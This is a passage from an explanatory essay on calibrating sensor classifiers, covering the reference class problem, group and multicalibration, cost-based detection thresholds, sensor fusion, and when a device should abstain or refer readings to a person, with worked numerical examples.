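Separating day from night improves the decision, but every reading belongs to other groups too. Suppose someone cleaned the camera this morning. Predictions from recently cleaned cameras are right 97% of the time, and predictions at night are right 75% of the time. If there are no labelled readings from clean cameras at night, the data support both 97% and 75% as the probability that tonight's prediction is right, and the decision threshold lies between them.

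Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is an obvious difficulty for definitions of probability as a frequency, since a single case has a different frequency in each class it belongs to. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other interpretations of probability face it too. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that someone who calls the 0.95 a credence, or degree of belief, still has to decide which facts should determine it.

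Using the narrowest possible class does not help. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer estimating whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. A class of people identical to Alice in every way would be empty, so the insurer has to include people who only resemble her and choose which resemblances count.

Roth and Tolbert think the problem is less serious for a model that makes many predictions. Suppose one classifier gives the night readings 0.95 and another gives them 0.75. They differ by 0.20, so at least one must be off by 0.10 or more on average, and labels from those readings will show which. Correcting that classifier lowers its Brier score. Since the score cannot fall below zero, repeating the procedure must eventually produce two models that rarely disagree by much. For two models with Brier scores of at most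 0.1, they estimate that around 34,000 labelled cases would bring the predictions to within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. (This comes from a formula that leaves out constant factors, so it is only a rough guide.)

However, two networks can agree and both be wrong. If both ignore the time of day, they would both output 0.95 at night, and the procedure would correct neither. Roth and Tolbert also accept that the problem remains for any single prediction.

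*On Individual Risk* (2014) finds a similar limit for a very strict form of calibration, in which forecasts must be calibrated on every selection of cases that the available information allows. Any two sets of forecasts that meet this requirement are essentially identical in the long run. But one could change the forecasts for any finite number of individuals and still meet it, so even this form of calibration does not determine one individual's risk.

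### Why nobody can check every reading

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that if exact inputs practically never repeat, no test on a finite dataset can determine whether an ordinary forecaster's confidence is right at each exact input, so such a test can't replace choosing a class.

For example, in one imaginary world, the classifier has a 75% chance of being right on every night reading. In another, it is always right on three quarters of the possible night readings and always wrong on the rest, with no pattern separating the two kinds. Labelled data would look the same in both worlds because no reading occurs twice, yet a confidence of 0.75 would be correct for every reading in the first world and for none in the second.

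The second world is far-fetched, and developers can rule it out by assuming that similar readings have similar probabilities. They can then estimate the probability at one reading from its neighbours. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) proves guarantees of this kind for predictions of numerical quantities under mild assumptions. However, if the only assumption is a limit on how fast the probability changes with each of d measurements, halving the typical error takes about 2^(d+2) times as many labels in the worst case. That is 8 times as many for one measurement and about four million times as many for twenty. A camera image contains millions of values, so developers need much stronger assumptions about which differences between images matter.

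*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* suggests compensating people for wrong probabilities. The forecaster offers each decision maker a bet that pays out when the forecast turns out badly, so the decision maker can act as if the probability were correct. This could work for an airline that predicts delays, but money is a poor remedy for a pedestrian hit by a car that failed to detect them.

### What calibration by group offers

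Developers can check calibration within groups they choose in advance, a middle ground between the overall average and the single reading. In the day and night example, 100 independent labels from the night would give an estimate of night accuracy with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is enough to show that the accuracy is well below 90%. Recalibrating night readings separately would then replace 0.95 with 0.75, and the device would not act.

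The number of labels limits how finely we can divide the data by condition to check calibration. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and a dirty lens, have 1,024 combinations, and 100 labels for each would mean about 100,000 labels. Multicalibration needs fewer because it requires calibration in each of a set of overlapping groups instead of in every combination. According to Roth and Tolbert, the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also grow as the rarest group gets rarer. If a condition occurs 1% of the time, a random sample needs about 10,000 labels to include 100 from that condition.

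For wearable sensors, the relevant group may be a single person. In *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026) trained a classifier to detect stress from wristband recordings of 15 people, testing it on each person after training it on the others. Its average accuracy was 93%, but it missed all 21 of one participant's stress periods. They did not measure calibration, but an average over the other 14 people would not have revealed this failure. Finding it would have required labels from that participant.

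Correcting a model's average calibration can also make a group worse off. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using records of 1.7 million operations in US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on 2013 data and updated them over the next ten years whenever overall calibration deteriorated. The updates narrowed some performance gaps between Black and White patients and between women and men, but widened others. An operator who updates a sensor classifier to correct its average calibration should therefore recheck the important groups.

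Even perfect calibration within a group holds only on average. Night readings come from both lit and dark streets, and a probability of 0.75 that is correct for night readings overall may be wrong for each kind of street.

### Choosing a threshold for detected objects

Setting a separate threshold for each condition can produce many false alarms. The night thresholds that Taylor, Picón and Dhakal set in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* kept misses within 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Part of the reason may be that 11% to 18% of objects never received a box, however low the threshold. If 18% of objects have no box, a detector can miss only another 2% before it exceeds the 20% limit, so it has to keep almost every doubtful box.

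A fixed limit on misses leaves the number of false alarms to chance. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that the user should state the exchange rate between the two errors. Let L be the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box contains a real object. Measured in false alarms, the expected costs are

cost of keeping the box = 1 − p

cost of dropping the box = L × p

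Keeping the box is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ Lp. Adding p to both sides gives 1 ≤ (1 + L)p, so the rule is to keep the box when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + L)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of L, the standard rule for minimizing expected loss is to raise an alarm when the predicted probability exceeds 1/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.50 for L = 1, 0.091 for L = 10, and 0.0099 for L = 100.

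The rule gives the lowest expected cost only if p is calibrated. Taylor and colleagues estimated p with decision trees trained on 21,831 labelled street images. The trees use the detector's score, the size and position of the box, its overlap with other boxes and some of the detector's internal outputs. On other images from the same collection, the trees' estimates had an ECE of only 0.11 percentage points.

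In real fog, from a different collection, this calibration failed near the decision threshold. With L = 10, keeping and dropping a box have equal expected loss at p = 0.091, but 17% of the foggy boxes near that threshold were real. Keeping such a box has an expected loss of 0.83, compared with 1.7 for dropping it. The rule therefore discarded boxes just below the threshold that it should probably have kept. The low ECE did not reveal this, partly because it covered an average of about 150 boxes per image, most of them presumably far from any threshold.

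They also found that, for a given L, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather hardly changed the total cost, which was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the cost with a single threshold. Weather made a large difference when the aim was to keep misses below 20% in every condition, but very little when the aim was to minimise the combined cost of misses and false alarms. Splitting the data into groups is therefore worthwhile only if it changes enough decisions. In the invented camera example, it changes every decision at night.

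### Abstaining and asking for help

When a prediction is unreliable, a device may have a third option besides acting and holding back, such as asking a person. Dietterich treats abstaining in this way as an action with its own loss. In the day and night example, the expected loss is 9(1 − p) for acting and p for holding back. If asking a person has a loss of 0.30 and the person is always right, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.30 and 0.967.

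At night, when p = 0.75, asking has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.75 for holding back. In daylight, when p = 0.99, acting has an expected loss of only 0.09. A device that uses the time of day would therefore act by day and ask at night, with an average expected loss of 0.125 per reading. A device that uses only the calibrated average of 0.95 would ask every time, with an expected loss of 0.30 per reading. So the option to ask does not make up for a confidence that mixes easy and difficult readings.

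Dietterich notes that calibrated probabilities make it easier to combine sensors, but relying on a camera's average confidence can make the combined result overconfident. Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian at night, when the odds that such a report is correct are 3 to 1, and the radar returns an echo that is nine times as likely with a real pedestrian as without one. If the two sensors make independent errors, the correct combined odds are 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964. Using the camera's average confidence of 0.95 instead gives 19 × 9 = 171 to 1, or 0.994, which underestimates the chance of error by a factor of about six. Independence is plausible at night because radar does not depend on daylight, but it is less plausible in a storm that disturbs both sensors.

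The device also has to detect when it should withhold a prediction. Farahani and colleagues built a monitor that compares the relationships between heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature with the wearer's normal pattern, and withholds the prediction if they look unusual. For the participant whose stress the classifier never detected, the monitor withheld predictions for 3 of the 21 stress periods, and the classifier missed the other 18. On a second dataset of 35 people, the monitor reduced false alerts from 94 to 92. Withholding the same share of predictions at random left 87, and withholding the least confident ones left 71. A classifier's confidence can therefore be a better basis for withholding predictions than a specially designed monitor, even when that confidence is unreliable for individual people.

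Abstaining takes little of people's time when difficult readings are rare and scattered, but conditions such as darkness persist. If a device refers readings to a person only at night, at a rate of 100 an hour, and each takes 30 seconds to check, it needs 50 minutes of attention per hour at night. Night falls on all the devices in a city at once, so seven devices would need about six people, even though the yearly average of about 8 minutes per hour for each device suggests that one person could supervise all seven. If the answers come too late, the device is in effect abstaining on every reading.

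High accuracy on the remaining predictions is little help when a classifier abstains on most of its input, as with the search-and-rescue segmenter that labelled only 1% of the real scene. A moving car cannot refuse to decide, because continuing at the same speed is also a decision. A device that will spend whole nights in conditions where it should abstain needs a fallback it can sustain all night. A car, for example, could drive slowly enough to stop for anything its other sensors detect.
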